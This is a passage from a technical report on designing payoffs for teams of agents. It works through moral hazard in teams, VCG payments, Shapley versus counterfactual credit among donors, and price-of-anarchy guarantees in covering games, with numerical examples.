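This argument assumes smooth shares, so it does not cover pay rules that jump at some level of output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof that covers every rule based on total output. Suppose both workers should exert effort 1 and one of them drops to 0.9. That worker saves 0.095 in effort cost, so its pay must fall by at least 0.095 to deter it. Nobody can tell which worker slackened, so the pay of both must fall by at least that much, or at least 0.19 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.1, and a budget-balanced rule cannot cut total pay by more than that.

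The theorem applies to any team of two or more whose output rises smoothly with each member's effort, with constant or diminishing returns. Members must care only about pay and their own effort, and the cost of effort must be smooth and convex. Efforts must also be hidden. If they were visible, the difference payoff with absence as the baseline would be e₁ for one worker and e₂ for the other. These payoffs add up to the output and lead both workers to exert effort 1.

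When efforts are hidden, the team can reach the optimum if it is willing to give up money. Under a scheme that follows Border, each worker might receive 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one exerts effort 1, the other gains 0.4 by doing the same and cannot gain anything by doing less. An outsider must keep the remaining 0.2, and the entire output if the workers miss the target. If the workers could divide that output between themselves afterwards, the threat of receiving nothing would not be credible.

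This gives the owner of a firm a role besides supervision. Holmstrom concludes that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the people who produce it. The scheme has a second equilibrium in which both workers do nothing, because one worker would have to spend 2 on effort to reach the target alone.

Such schemes also depend on attitudes to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that Holmstrom's remedy generally fails if workers dislike risk and luck affects output. Rasmusen instead proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the workers when output is low. Among budget-balanced contracts, which keep all the money within the team, it can reach the optimum in the most cases. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that a team that works together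 repeatedly can also support efficient effort without an outsider, by using bonuses that its members have reason to keep paying.

### Paying people to tell the truth

Team members may also have information the team needs to make a good decision. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* gives the example of the cyclist Mark Cavendish, who complained that team managers had the riders work for an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish was strong. Managers need to know each rider's condition to choose well, but a rider who wants support has a reason to exaggerate how strong he is.

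The pay rules in Groves remove that reason. In a *Groves payment*, each agent receives the total value that the other agents report for the chosen outcome, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. With its own value for the outcome added, the agent's payoff is the team value minus that amount, so the agent wants the outcome with the highest team value. This payoff is aligned for the same reason a difference payoff is.

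The best-known version is the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism*, which subtracts the highest value the others could have had if the agent were absent. The agent therefore pays for the harm its presence does to the others. Garrido-Merchán works through an auction of two items, A and B. Bidder 1 values A at 6 and bidder 2 values B at 5, and neither wants the other item. Bidder 3 values the pair at 9 and either item alone at 0. The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of 11.

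| Bidder | Others' best total without this bidder | Others' total in the chosen allocation | Payment | Own value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The last column equals 11 minus the first number in each row, so it is a difference payoff whose baseline is the bidder's absence. Bidder 1 cannot raise its payoff by lying. A bid of 10 would leave its payment at 4, and a bid of 3 would lose the item to bidder 3. If bidder 3 offered 12 for the pair, it would win but pay 11 for something it values at 9.

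Here the counterfactual reallocates the items among the other bidders, whereas the difference payoff in the covering games keeps the other agents' actions fixed. The change is necessary because a bidder's report affects what the others get. If the mechanism removed bidder 3 but kept the others' allocation fixed, bidder 3 could offer 20, take both items and pay nothing.

The seller in the auction keeps the payments, which add up to 7, but a group decision may have no seller. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the rule for deciding whether to build something. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the net amount by which the others prefer the opposite decision. Suppose three people value a project at 6, −4 and −1. The total is 1, so they build it. Without the first person the total would be −5, so the first person pays 5. The other two pay nothing, because the group would still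 build without either of them.

If the first person's payment of 5 leaves the group, the members are worse off by 4 in total than if they had never built the project. If the payment goes to the other two people, they have a reason to lie. The second person could report −4.5 instead of −4. This would raise the first person's payment, and therefore the refund, by 0.5 without changing the decision.

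Green and Laffont (1979) state that every mechanism that makes efficient decisions and makes honesty each agent's best choice, whatever the others report, is equivalent to a Groves mechanism. Holmstrom (1979) extends this to any range of possible preferences in which one set of preferences can change smoothly into another without leaving the range, and shows by example that the result can fail otherwise. Where the result holds, a designer who wants both properties can adjust only the amount that an agent's report cannot affect, and in general no choice of that amount makes the payments balance for all preferences.

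Agents can also cheat together. In the auction, if bidders 1 and 2 both bid 9, each still wins its item, but neither seems to harm the others, who already get 9 and could get no more without that bidder. Both payments therefore fall to zero. Green and Laffont suggested a version that uses only a sample of the agents, to make such agreements costly and unlikely.

### A fixed budget and private costs

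Asking everyone for a report may be impractical for a large platform that pays for videos, data or computing power. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies payments that require no reports. A platform has a fixed budget and sees who takes part, but only the agents know what taking part costs them. Each agent takes part if its payment covers its cost. The platform wants the most valuable set of participants whose total cost is within the budget.

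One natural rule divides the whole budget in proportion to the participants' Shapley values. The paper proves that under this rule the game may have no pure equilibrium, even with only four agents and even if each agent's cost is a tiny part of the budget.

One version of its example, rescaled to a budget of 78, has four agents whose contributions are worth 20, 17, 48 and 41 alone. Some contributions overlap, by 2 between agents 1 and 2, 5 between agents 2 and 3, 10 between agents 2 and 4, and 31 between agents 3 and 4. A group's value is the sum of its members' contributions minus the overlaps between them, and an agent's Shapley value is its own contribution minus half of each of its overlaps. Taking part costs the agents 19.5, 13, 15.6 and 26, respectively.

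| Taking part | Group value | Agent that changes | Its payment for taking part | Its cost | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 68 | 2 | 13.5 | 13 | Joins |
| 1, 2, 3 | 78 | 1 | 19 | 19.5 | Leaves |
| 2, 3 | 60 | 4 | 26.65 | 26 | Joins |
| 2, 3, 4 | 60 | 2 | 12.35 | 13 | Leaves |
| 3, 4 | 58 | 1 | 20 | 19.5 | Joins |
| 1, 3, 4 | 78 | 4 | 25.5 | 26 | Leaves |

After the last step, agents 1 and 3 are again the only participants, and the cycle can repeat. The remaining groups are not stable either, because agent 3 joins any group that lacks it, agent 1 joins if agent 3 is alone, and agent 1 leaves if all four take part.

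This does not contradict the theorem of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues. The platform pays out 78 whether the group is worth 58 or 78, and when a fixed sum is paid as long as anyone participates, each participant's Shapley value is an equal share. Dividing the money in proportion to Shapley values computed from the group's value is a different rule, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

Anagnostides and colleagues obtain a guarantee by replacing the Shapley value with the difference payoff. Each participant receives the budget multiplied by the fraction of the group's value that would disappear without it. If contributions have diminishing returns, these fractions add up to at most 1, so the platform never overspends. A pure equilibrium always exists as long as each agent's cost is below the budget, because every profitable change raises

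v(S) × Π (1 − cᵢ/B),

where S is the set of participants, B is the budget, cᵢ is agent i's cost, and the product runs over the participants. This is an ordinal potential, apart from a technical adjustment for groups that are worth nothing. It is lower for groups with high costs, so its maximum need not be the most valuable group that the budget allows.

In the example, the new rule has two equilibria. Agents 1 and 3 take part in one, worth 68, and agents 2 and 3 take part in the other, worth 60. The best affordable group is worth 78. When costs are small relative to the budget, the paper proves a guarantee of nearly half the best affordable value at every pure equilibrium, and no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half.

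The Shapley rule may still work reasonably well in practice. Agents that keep adjusting may not settle on one joint action. The paper considers agents that learn until, on average, none would have done better by always taking part or always staying out. For small costs, the average value under the Shapley rule then has almost the same guarantee of one half.

### Two donors and one project

Philanthropists have argued about the same choice between Shapley and counterfactual credit. Suppose two donors have 1,000 dollars each. They can jointly fund a 2,000-dollar project worth 15, or each can fund a separate 1,000-dollar project worth 10. The joint project achieves nothing if only one of them contributes.

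| What the donors fund | Total value | Counterfactual credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the joint project | 15 | 15, 15 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| Donor 1 the joint project, donor 2 a separate one | 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Both separate projects | 20 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

Counterfactual credit, which is the difference payoff with absence as the baseline, gives each donor 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one. Two donors who want as much credit as possible may therefore choose the joint project and produce a total of 15 instead of 20. Shapley credit gives each donor 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so the only equilibrium is for both to fund separate projects.

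But suppose donor 2 has already paid for half of the joint project and cannot get the money back. Donor 1 can complete it, which makes the total value 15, or fund a separate project, which makes the total 10. Under counterfactual credit, donor 1 gets more for completing the joint project (15) than for funding the separate one (10). Under Shapley credit that still treats donor 2 as undecided, donor 1 gets 7.5 for completing the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so it chooses the separate project and the total is 5 lower. Under counterfactual credit, it is an equilibrium for both donors to fund the joint project, because neither can raise the total by changing its choice alone.

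*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (Davidmanheim, 2023) argues for Shapley credit because donors rarely work alone. A charity's mosquito nets save lives only because local partners distribute them, officials collect data on malaria, and families use them. A donor who claims full credit for saving a life with every 5,000 dollars leaves no credit for anyone else. Davidmanheim also argues that counterfactual reasoning makes funders try to draw money out of one another when they could cooperate.

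Another example in the post has three vaccine teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If all three try, each has a 12.5% chance of being the only team to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Davidmanheim worries that if each team counts only its 12.5%, none may get funding.

A commenter, tobycrisford, replies that 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to try. If they are also deciding, and might stay out, each team's expected contribution is higher. The commenter suggests a test case in which a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2:

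| Teams that try | Expected total, after costs | Added by one more team joining | Shapley credit per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 1/3 |

Under Shapley credit, a third team joins because it gets 1/3 instead of the 0 it gets by staying out, and the total falls to 1. Under counterfactual credit, the third team stays out because it would receive −1. Either one or two teams try, and both outcomes are optimal. The teams overlap, as the agents do at site A in Game 1. In the donors' case, each half of the joint project is worthless without the other, and counterfactual credit can leave the donors at the worse of two equilibria.

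One proposed compromise is to use Shapley credit only while the other agents' decisions are "still 'live'", a view that Davidmanheim quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord and accepts. If donor 2's money is already committed, donor 1 is the only live agent, and its Shapley credit equals its counterfactual credit. Davidmanheim adds that large funders give repeatedly and respond to one another, so decisions that look fixed this year may change next year. This is a good reason to include other funders' reactions in the counterfactual, but it doesn't show that dividing the credit would lead to better choices. The vaccine case is a counterexample, even though all three decisions in it are live.

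Another commenter, MichaelStJules, argues that Shapley values can assign credit but should not be used to decide what to do. Davidmanheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited the post, but objected that people told to "just model counterfactuals better" still don't learn how to cooperate. The table of the donors' choices supports both points. Counterfactual credit correctly values each donor's own change of plan, but the donors have to talk to each other to move from 15 to 20.

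### Credit as a record and credit as an incentive

Specifying what the credit is for resolves much of the dispute. After the two donors have funded the joint project, the credit in a report on who achieved what should add up to 15, because crediting each donor with 15 would count the same benefit twice. The Shapley value gives a division that is fair according to its four properties. Before the donors choose, however, they need to know how each choice would change the total, which is what the difference payoff measures.

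Anagnostides and colleagues draw a similar line between dividing the value of something that already exists and designing payments that influence whether people contribute. They mention proposals to compensate copyright owners for AI-generated outputs by Shapley value, which divide existing value. But once people expect to be paid this way, the division also becomes an incentive. For example, Parallel, which builds a search engine for AI agents, has launched a service that pays publishers and other sources according to their estimated Shapley values, so these sources can respond to the formula.

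Suppose one publisher has a fact that is worth 12 to the search engine, and a second publisher copies it. The copy adds nothing, but under the Shapley value each publisher receives 6, and a third publisher with the same fact would reduce each share to 4. The difference payoff gives the copier nothing, so a publisher loses by copying if copying has any cost. It also gives the original publisher nothing once a copy exists, because the search engine could get the fact from the copier. To reward the original publisher, the search engine would have to find out who published first and leave later copies out of the counterfactual.

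## Suboptimal equilibria that remain, and how bad they can be

In Game 1, difference payoffs remove the bad equilibrium that equal sharing produces. In Game 2 they create one. With absence as the baseline, the payoffs in Game 2 are as follows, with agent 1's first:

| Game 2, difference payoffs | Agent 2 at A | Agent 2 at C |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 at A | 0, 0 | 10, 1 |
| Agent 1 at B | 9, 10 | 9, 1 |

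The optimum (B, A), worth 19, is a strict equilibrium, as the general proof implies. (A, C), worth only 11, is also a strict equilibrium. From there, agent 1's payoff would drop from 10 to 9 if it moved to B, and agent 2's would drop from 1 to 0 if it moved to A. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 11/19, or about 0.58. Under equal sharing, both are 1.

Getting from (A, C) to (B, A) in Game 2 requires both agents to move, and whichever moves first lowers the team value from 11 to 10. Difference payoffs never reward a move that lowers the team value, so neither agent moves first. Under equal sharing, agent 2 moves to A because half of 10 is more than the 1 it receives at C. This halves what agent 1 receives at A, so agent 1 moves to B and the team value rises to 19. Equal sharing thus helps the team in Game 2 through the same incentive to crowd in on another agent that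 harms it in Game 1.

### Two people who each do the most good

Moral philosophers know the same problem from an example with two people, Whiff and Poof, which Donald Regan, in *Utilitarianism and co-operation* (1980), used against act utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism is the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences, given what everyone else does. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and the numbers measure the total good:

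| Total good | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each is doing the most good possible given the other's choice, because pushing alone would reduce the total from 6 to 0. Both therefore satisfy act utilitarianism, yet they produce 6 instead of the optimal 10. In this report's terms, neither pushing is a strict equilibrium under team payoffs, with 60% of the optimal value. Difference payoffs have the same equilibria, whatever the baseline.

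A rule such as "do your part in the best joint plan" doesn't solve the problem either. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* points out that such theories fail when only one person follows them. For example, if Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't, the total is 0.

Regan's remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, makes the right action depend on who else is willing to cooperate. Those who are willing identify one another and carry out the best plan available to them as a group, treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they both push. If Poof is unwilling and doesn't push, Whiff doesn't push either, and they still get 6. The payoffs stay the same, but the agents no longer choose separately, and they need a way to recognise each other as cooperators. Hayward's *Doing Our Best?* makes a related objection to act utilitarianism, which is that it treats other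 people's behaviour as given even though other moral agents are also deciding what to do, based partly on what they think morality requires.

The loss in such a game can be arbitrarily large. If both pushing were worth 1,000 instead of 10, neither pushing would still be a strict equilibrium, but it would yield only 0.6% of the optimal value. If both pushing were worth a million, neither pushing would yield 0.0006%. Difference payoffs therefore guarantee a price of stability of 1 in every game, but they don't guarantee a price of anarchy above 0 unless the team value has further structure.

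### Diminishing returns guarantee half

The structure that helps most is diminishing returns. Liu, Chong and colleagues give the standard definition in their survey *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* (2019). Let V(S) be the value of a set of choices S. V is *submodular* if, whenever the set S is contained in a larger set T and the choice j is in neither,

V(S and j) − V(S) ≥ V(T and j) − V(T).

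A new choice thus adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. Sensors that each cover a circle of ground are an example, because a new circle overlaps at least as much with many existing circles as with a few of them. Covering games are also submodular, since an agent adds its site's full value if nobody else is there and nothing otherwise. Regan's example is not submodular, because the first push changes the total by −6 and the second by +10.

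Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that, if the team value is submodular and an extra choice never lowers it, every equilibrium of certain games is worth at least half the optimum. Liu and colleagues state the two conditions on payoffs:

- Each agent's payoff is at least what the team would lose if that agent dropped out.
- The payoffs add up to no more than the team value.

Difference payoffs with absence as the baseline meet the first condition exactly, and diminishing returns ensure the second. The proof for these payoffs has four steps. Let a be any equilibrium and o an optimum, and suppose doing nothing is worth 0.

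1. Imagine that every agent makes both its equilibrium choice and its optimal choice. The extra choices do no harm, so V(o) ≤ V(a and o).
2. Start from a and add the optimal choices one at a time. Because of diminishing returns, agent i's optimal choice adds no more here than it would add to the other agents' equilibrium choices alone.
3. That second amount is the difference payoff agent i would get by switching to its optimal choice. Agent i is at an equilibrium, so the amount is no more than its present payoff. Hence V(a and o) − V(a) is at most the sum of the present payoffs.
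4. Now build up the equilibrium from nothing, one agent at a time. The agents' additions sum to V(a), and each is at least as large as that agent's difference payoff, which measures what it adds when all the others are already there. The present payoffs therefore sum to at most V(a).

Together these steps give V(o) ≤ V(a) + V(a).

In Game 2, the equilibrium (A, C) is worth 11. Its choices and the optimal choices together cover all three sites and are worth 20, which is 9 more than the equilibrium and at least the optimal 19. The payoffs at the equilibrium are 10 and 1, which sum to 11, so the optimum can be worth at most 11 + 11 = 22.

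The bound of one half cannot be improved for difference payoffs. If B were worth 9.9 and C only 0.1, (A, C) would still be an equilibrium, worth 10.1, which is just over half the optimum of 19.9. Equal sharing also meets Vetta's conditions, so it has the same guarantee, which covers both pure and mixed equilibria.

The guarantee is higher when choices overlap less. Vetta measured overlap by a *curvature* c, the largest fraction of its stand-alone contribution that an agent can lose when the other equilibrium choices and the optimal ones are present. Every equilibrium is then worth at least 1/(1 + c) of the optimum. If c is 1/4, for example, the guarantee is 80%. In the covering games c is 1, because an agent at an occupied site adds nothing.

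With increasing returns, difference payoffs can do worse than a much cruder rule. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) studies sites that yield w(n) times their basic value when n agents are there, where w(1) = 1 and each extra agent adds at least as much as the one before. Suppose that two agents produce four times as much as one, and that both can choose between site X, worth 1 to a single agent, and site Y, worth 2.9. If both are at X, the team value is 4 and each agent's difference payoff is 4 − 1 = 3. An agent that moved to Y alone would receive 2.9, so both stay at X, although they would produce 11.6 together at Y.

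If each agent's payoff were the basic value of its site, regardless of the other agents, both would choose Y. But this rule can fail too. If each agent also had a site of its own worth 1.1, and the only shared site was worth 1, both would choose their own sites and produce 2.2 instead of 4. Even so, Singh and Brown prove that no rule based on a site's value and the number of agents there can guarantee more than n/w(n) of the optimum, and that this rule achieves that bound. The guarantee is 2/4 for these two agents and only 1/10 for ten agents with w(n) = n².

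### The trade-off between the best and the worst equilibrium

The designer of a covering game can choose how to reward agents that share a site. Suppose each of the j agents at a site receives a fraction f(j) of the site's value, with f(1) = 1. Difference payoffs set f(j) = 0 for j > 1, and equal sharing sets f(j) = 1/j. Ramaswamy and colleagues ask which f gives the best guarantees over all covering games, considering only rules where f(j) never increases with j.

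Two kinds of game favour opposite choices of f. In the first, which generalises Game 1, j agents can all choose a common site worth 1, and each also has a site of its own worth slightly less than f(j). Everyone goes to the common site, and the team collects 1. If all but one went to their own sites, the team would collect almost 1 + (j − 1)f(j). The sites that agents abandon are therefore more valuable when f(j) is larger. Since everyone going to the common site is the only equilibrium, this game limits the price of stability.

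The other kind extends Game 2 into a chain. Suppose f(2) = 1/3. The first agent holds a site worth 1 and could move to an empty site that is also worth 1. The second holds a site worth 1/3 and could join the first, the third holds a site worth 1/9 and could join the second, and so on. Nobody gains by moving, because an agent who joins the one ahead receives a third of a site worth three times its own. The team collects 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.5. If everyone moved up one place, the team would also collect the empty site, for a total of about 2.5. Such a chain yields 1/(2 − f(2)) of the optimum, so a larger f(2) gives a better result here. With difference payoffs, only the first two agents matter, and the ratio is 1/2.

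For any rule of this type, Ramaswamy and colleagues derive exact formulas. If at most k agents can use the same site,

price of stability = the smallest value of 1 / (1 + (j − 1)f(j)) for j from 1 to k,

price of anarchy = 1 / (1 + χ),

where χ is the largest of the numbers j·f(j) − f(j + 1), for j from 1 to k − 1, and (k − 1)f(k).

The next table applies the formulas to four rules, with no limit on the number of agents per site. The second rule is intermediate and lies on the boundary of what is possible.

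| Rule | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Gairing | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.180 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Equal sharing | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference rule is the only one with a price of stability of 1, because the formula gives 1 only if f(j) = 0 whenever agents share. Martin Gairing's 2009 rule has the highest possible price of anarchy, 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. But its price of stability is no higher, so in some games even the best equilibrium loses more than a third of the optimal value. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that, for every rule, raising the guarantee for the worst equilibrium above one half lowers the guarantee for the best one. Equal sharing has the lowest price of stability of the four and a price of anarchy no better than the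 difference rule's.

Even a central planner cannot guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum in polynomial time unless P = NP, and this holds even when all agents can choose among the same options. Agents that follow Gairing's rule achieve at least this share at every equilibrium, and each agent needs to know only the values of the sites open to it and how many agents are at each.

If no site can have more than two agents, Gairing's formula gives f(2) = 1/2, which is equal sharing. Both guarantees are then 2/3.

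In the two running games, only f(2) matters. In Game 1, an agent that shares A receives 10·f(2), compared with 4 at B. The agents separate if f(2) is below 0.4. In Game 2, agent 2 leaves C to join agent 1 at A if 10·f(2) is more than 1, so the bad equilibrium disappears if f(2) is above 0.1. Agent 1 then prefers B, as long as f(2) is below 0.9. Any f(2) above 0.1 and below 0.4 therefore makes every equilibrium in both games an optimum:

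| Rule | f(2) | Equilibrium values in Game 1 | Equilibrium values in Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0 | 14 | 11 and 19 |
| Intermediate | 0.333 | 14 | 19 |
| Gairing | 0.418 | 10 | 19 |
| Equal sharing | 0.5 | 10 | 19 |

Gairing's rule, which has the best worst-case guarantee, narrowly fails in Game 1 because 4.18 is more than 4.

No value of f(2) works in every game. For example, f(2) = 0.25 is optimal in both games as they stand. But if B in Game 1 were worth 2 instead of 4, both agents would go to A for 2.5 each, and the team would collect 10 instead of 12. If C in Game 2 were worth 3 instead of 1, agent 2 would stay there, and (A, C) would again be an equilibrium, worth 13 instead of 19. Designers who know roughly what the alternatives are worth can choose f accordingly, but the worst-case guarantees don't assume this knowledge.

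### Escaping the trade-off with more information

The trade-off applies to rules that use only a site's value and the number of agents there. A rule that gives every agent the whole team value uses far more information, but its price of anarchy is still 1/2. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that one well-chosen extra number is enough to achieve both of the best guarantees at once.

Their *state-based rule* lets each agent switch between the difference rule and Gairing's rule. An agent compares two values:

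- V, the value of the best site open to it that no other agent covers.
- x, the value of the best uncovered site that a chain of replacements could fill. In such a chain, the agent takes over another agent's site, that agent takes over a third agent's site, and so on, until the last one moves to the uncovered site. A site that the agent could fill directly also counts.

If V is at least x, the agent uses the difference rule. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule, which gives it an incentive to join another agent and start the chain.

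At (A, C) in Game 2, agent 2's best site without another agent is C, so V = 1. But agent 2 could take over A, and agent 1 could then move to B, so x = 9. Agent 2 therefore uses Gairing's rule, receives at least 4.18 for sharing A, and moves there. Agent 1's best site without another agent is now B, and no chain leads to a better one, so agent 1 uses the difference rule. This rule gives it 0 at A and 9 at B, so it moves to B. At (B, A), both agents use the difference rule and neither moves.

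An optimum is always an equilibrium under this rule, so the price of stability is 1. If x were greater than V for some agent at an optimum, carrying out the chain would cover a site worth x and uncover at most one worth V. This would raise the team value, which is impossible at an optimum. Every agent at an optimum therefore uses the difference rule. An agent cannot change which rule applies to it by changing its own action, and under the difference rule no agent gains by leaving an optimum. For the worst equilibrium, Ramaswamy and colleagues convert each equilibrium of the state-based rule into an equilibrium of another game that uses only Gairing's rule and whose optimum is at least as valuable. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 − 1/e.

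Someone has to compute x and send it to each agent, and x changes as the agents move. It is an open question whether the same guarantees are possible with less information. A designer can also keep the difference rule and use a learning process that tends to move agents out of bad equilibria.

### When agents cannot all see one another

All these guarantees assume that an agent knows how many others are at each site it could choose. Singh and Brown show that if even one agent cannot observe one other agent, no payoff rule of this type can guarantee more than half of the optimum in covering games, so the advantage of Gairing's rule disappears.

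Game 2 shows why. Suppose agent 1 cannot see agent 2. Agent 1 then always believes it is alone, and any rule that rewards it with a positive fraction of a site's value makes A, worth 10, look better than B, worth 9. It therefore goes to A whatever agent 2 does. The team collects 10 or 11, and the optimum is no longer an equilibrium. If instead agent 2 could not see agent 1, agent 2 would go to A, agent 1 would see it there, and difference payoffs would lead agent 1 to choose B. The missing information is harmless in that case because agent 1, which has the good alternative, can still respond.

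Losses grow with the number of agents that cannot see any others. Singh and Brown call an agent *blind* if it sees nobody but others can see it, and *isolated* if it sees nobody and nobody sees it. Suppose three blind agents can each choose a common site worth 10 or a site of their own worth 9.9, and a fourth agent can only go to the common site. All four go to the common site, and the team collects 10 instead of 39.7.

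| Who can see whom (covering games with n agents) | Highest possible guarantee | Guarantee of the difference rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | At least 1 − 1/e | 1/2 |
| In every pair, at least one sees the other, but not everyone sees everyone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| κ agents are blind or isolated, at least one of them blind | 1/(1 + κ) or 1/n, whichever is larger | The same |
| κ agents are isolated and none is blind | At most 1/(1 + κ) or 1/n, whichever is larger | 1/(2 + κ) or 1/n, whichever is larger |

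In the last two rows, the remaining agents see everyone except the isolated agents. The second row includes teams that act in a fixed order, with each agent seeing only those before it. The difference rule guarantees half of the optimum for such a team of any size, and no other rule of this type can guarantee more. With full information, a designer concerned only with the worst equilibrium would prefer Gairing's rule, so limited information strengthens the case for difference payoffs.

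These bounds apply only to pure equilibria, so they don't apply to games that have none, which may happen in some information networks. Teams made up only of blind, isolated and fully sighted agents always have a pure equilibrium.

For other networks and team values, a designer can compute the best rule. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) expresses the problem as a linear program, which standard software can solve. Its calculations suggested that the difference rule was the best for covering games with blind agents, and the 2026 paper then proved this. Calculations for other values with diminishing returns suggest that designers need not predict communication failures, because when some agents become blind, the rule that is best with full information still performs almost as well as a rule made for the damaged network.

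### Equilibria that no group can improve

In Game 2, both agents would have to change their actions to leave the bad equilibrium, and so would Whiff and Poof. Letting agents decide in groups is therefore a natural remedy. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies teams that maximise a common value, and defines a *k-strong Nash equilibrium* as a joint action at which no group of k or fewer agents can raise that value by changing its actions together. When k = 1, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium under team payoffs, and when k is the number of agents, it is a joint action that achieves the highest possible team value.

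Such an equilibrium always exists, because no group can improve on an optimum. Groups that keep making improvements eventually reach such an equilibrium, just as single agents do in a game with a potential. In covering games, the guarantee rises from half the optimum for k = 1 to the full optimum when all agents can decide together. Ferguson and colleagues calculate the values in between with a linear program, and the follow-up, *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (2023), plots the same rise for 20 agents.

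Joint changes by pairs are enough in Game 2 but not in longer chains of moves. Suppose three agents hold sites worth 10, 10 and 1, for a total of 21. The first could move to an empty site worth 9, the second could take the first agent's site, and the third could take the second's. If all three moved, the team would have 9 + 10 + 10 = 29, but if only two moved, it would have at most 20. No pair gains by moving, so the team stays at 72% of the optimum. A group of three would find the improvement, but larger groups have many more joint changes to check.

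Team and difference payoffs have the same Nash equilibria, but they can lead to different group decisions. When the agents in Game 2 move together from (A, C) to (B, A), each agent's team payoff rises from 11 to 19. But agent 1's difference payoff falls from 10 to 9, while agent 2's rises from 1 to 10. If agent 1 cares only about its own difference payoff, it will refuse the move. The group therefore has to maximise the team value, or a difference payoff calculated for the whole group.

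Group stability is less dependable with selfish payoffs. A joint action that no group wants to leave may not exist, and stability against fairly large groups may still guarantee none of the optimal value. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) gives an extreme case, a game over T > 2 time steps in which doing nothing can be stable against every group of up to T − 2 agents, although the optimum has positive value. When the price function is ascending, stability against groups of T − 1 guarantees at least 1/T of the optimum, which is about 4% for 24 time steps.

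Max k-cut games on unweighted networks are selfish games in which each agent chooses one of k colours and wants as many neighbours as possible to have a different colour. *Symbiosis as a systemic catalyst and the impossibility of coalitions* (2026) proves that at an optimum of such a game, no group can recolour itself so that all its members gain. This doesn't rule out worse equilibria.

### Whether learning agents reach the worst equilibria

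The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium, however unlikely agents are to reach it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it a poor guide to how learning agents behave. Its main examples are congestion games in which the cost of each resource rises linearly with use. In the standard version, the total cost at an equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible total cost. Textbooks construct games that reach this ratio, which proves that the bound can't be lowered.

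Piliouras and colleagues find that the worst equilibria in those games repel learners. To reach the ratio of 5/2, agents must be exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, so almost any small disturbance gives some agent a reason to leave. In one textbook game with three agents, the bad equilibrium has the highest potential in the game, and the agents' learning lowers the potential. Under the learning processes they study, the share of starting points that lead to these equilibria is zero. Changing the costs slightly to make the equilibrium strict makes the share positive, but it stays very small.

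Game 2 behaves similarly. Under team or difference payoffs, agent 1 prefers A only if agent 2 chooses A less than 10% of the time, and agent 2 prefers C only if agent 1 chooses A more than 90% of the time. If the starting probabilities are random and each agent gradually shifts towards whichever action is currently better, both agents move directly to the optimum from 81% of starting points and directly to (A, C) from 1%. From the remaining 18%, the result depends on how fast each agent adjusts. In this family of games, the bad equilibrium becomes harder to reach as it gets worse. For example, if B is worth 9.9 and C 0.1, the price of anarchy falls to 0.51, and about 98% of starting points lead directly to the optimum.

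Other games lack this pattern. Suppose that in Regan's example both pushing is worth 1,000, neither pushing is worth 6, and a single push causes a loss of 10,000. Each agent then prefers not to push unless the other pushes at least 48% of the time. Two cautious learners who start below that level will settle on not pushing, so they can easily end up with 6, which is 0.6% of the optimum.

Piliouras and colleagues also object to the ratio itself, because adding a constant to everyone's payoff changes it without changing any agent's behaviour. Here is what happens in Game 2 if the team also has a fixed income or a fixed running cost:

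| Constant added to the team value | Value at (A, C) | Value at (B, A) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 11 | 19 | 0.58 |
| +100 | 111 | 119 | 0.93 |

The agents' difference payoffs are the same in all three rows, and the team always loses 8 at the bad equilibrium.

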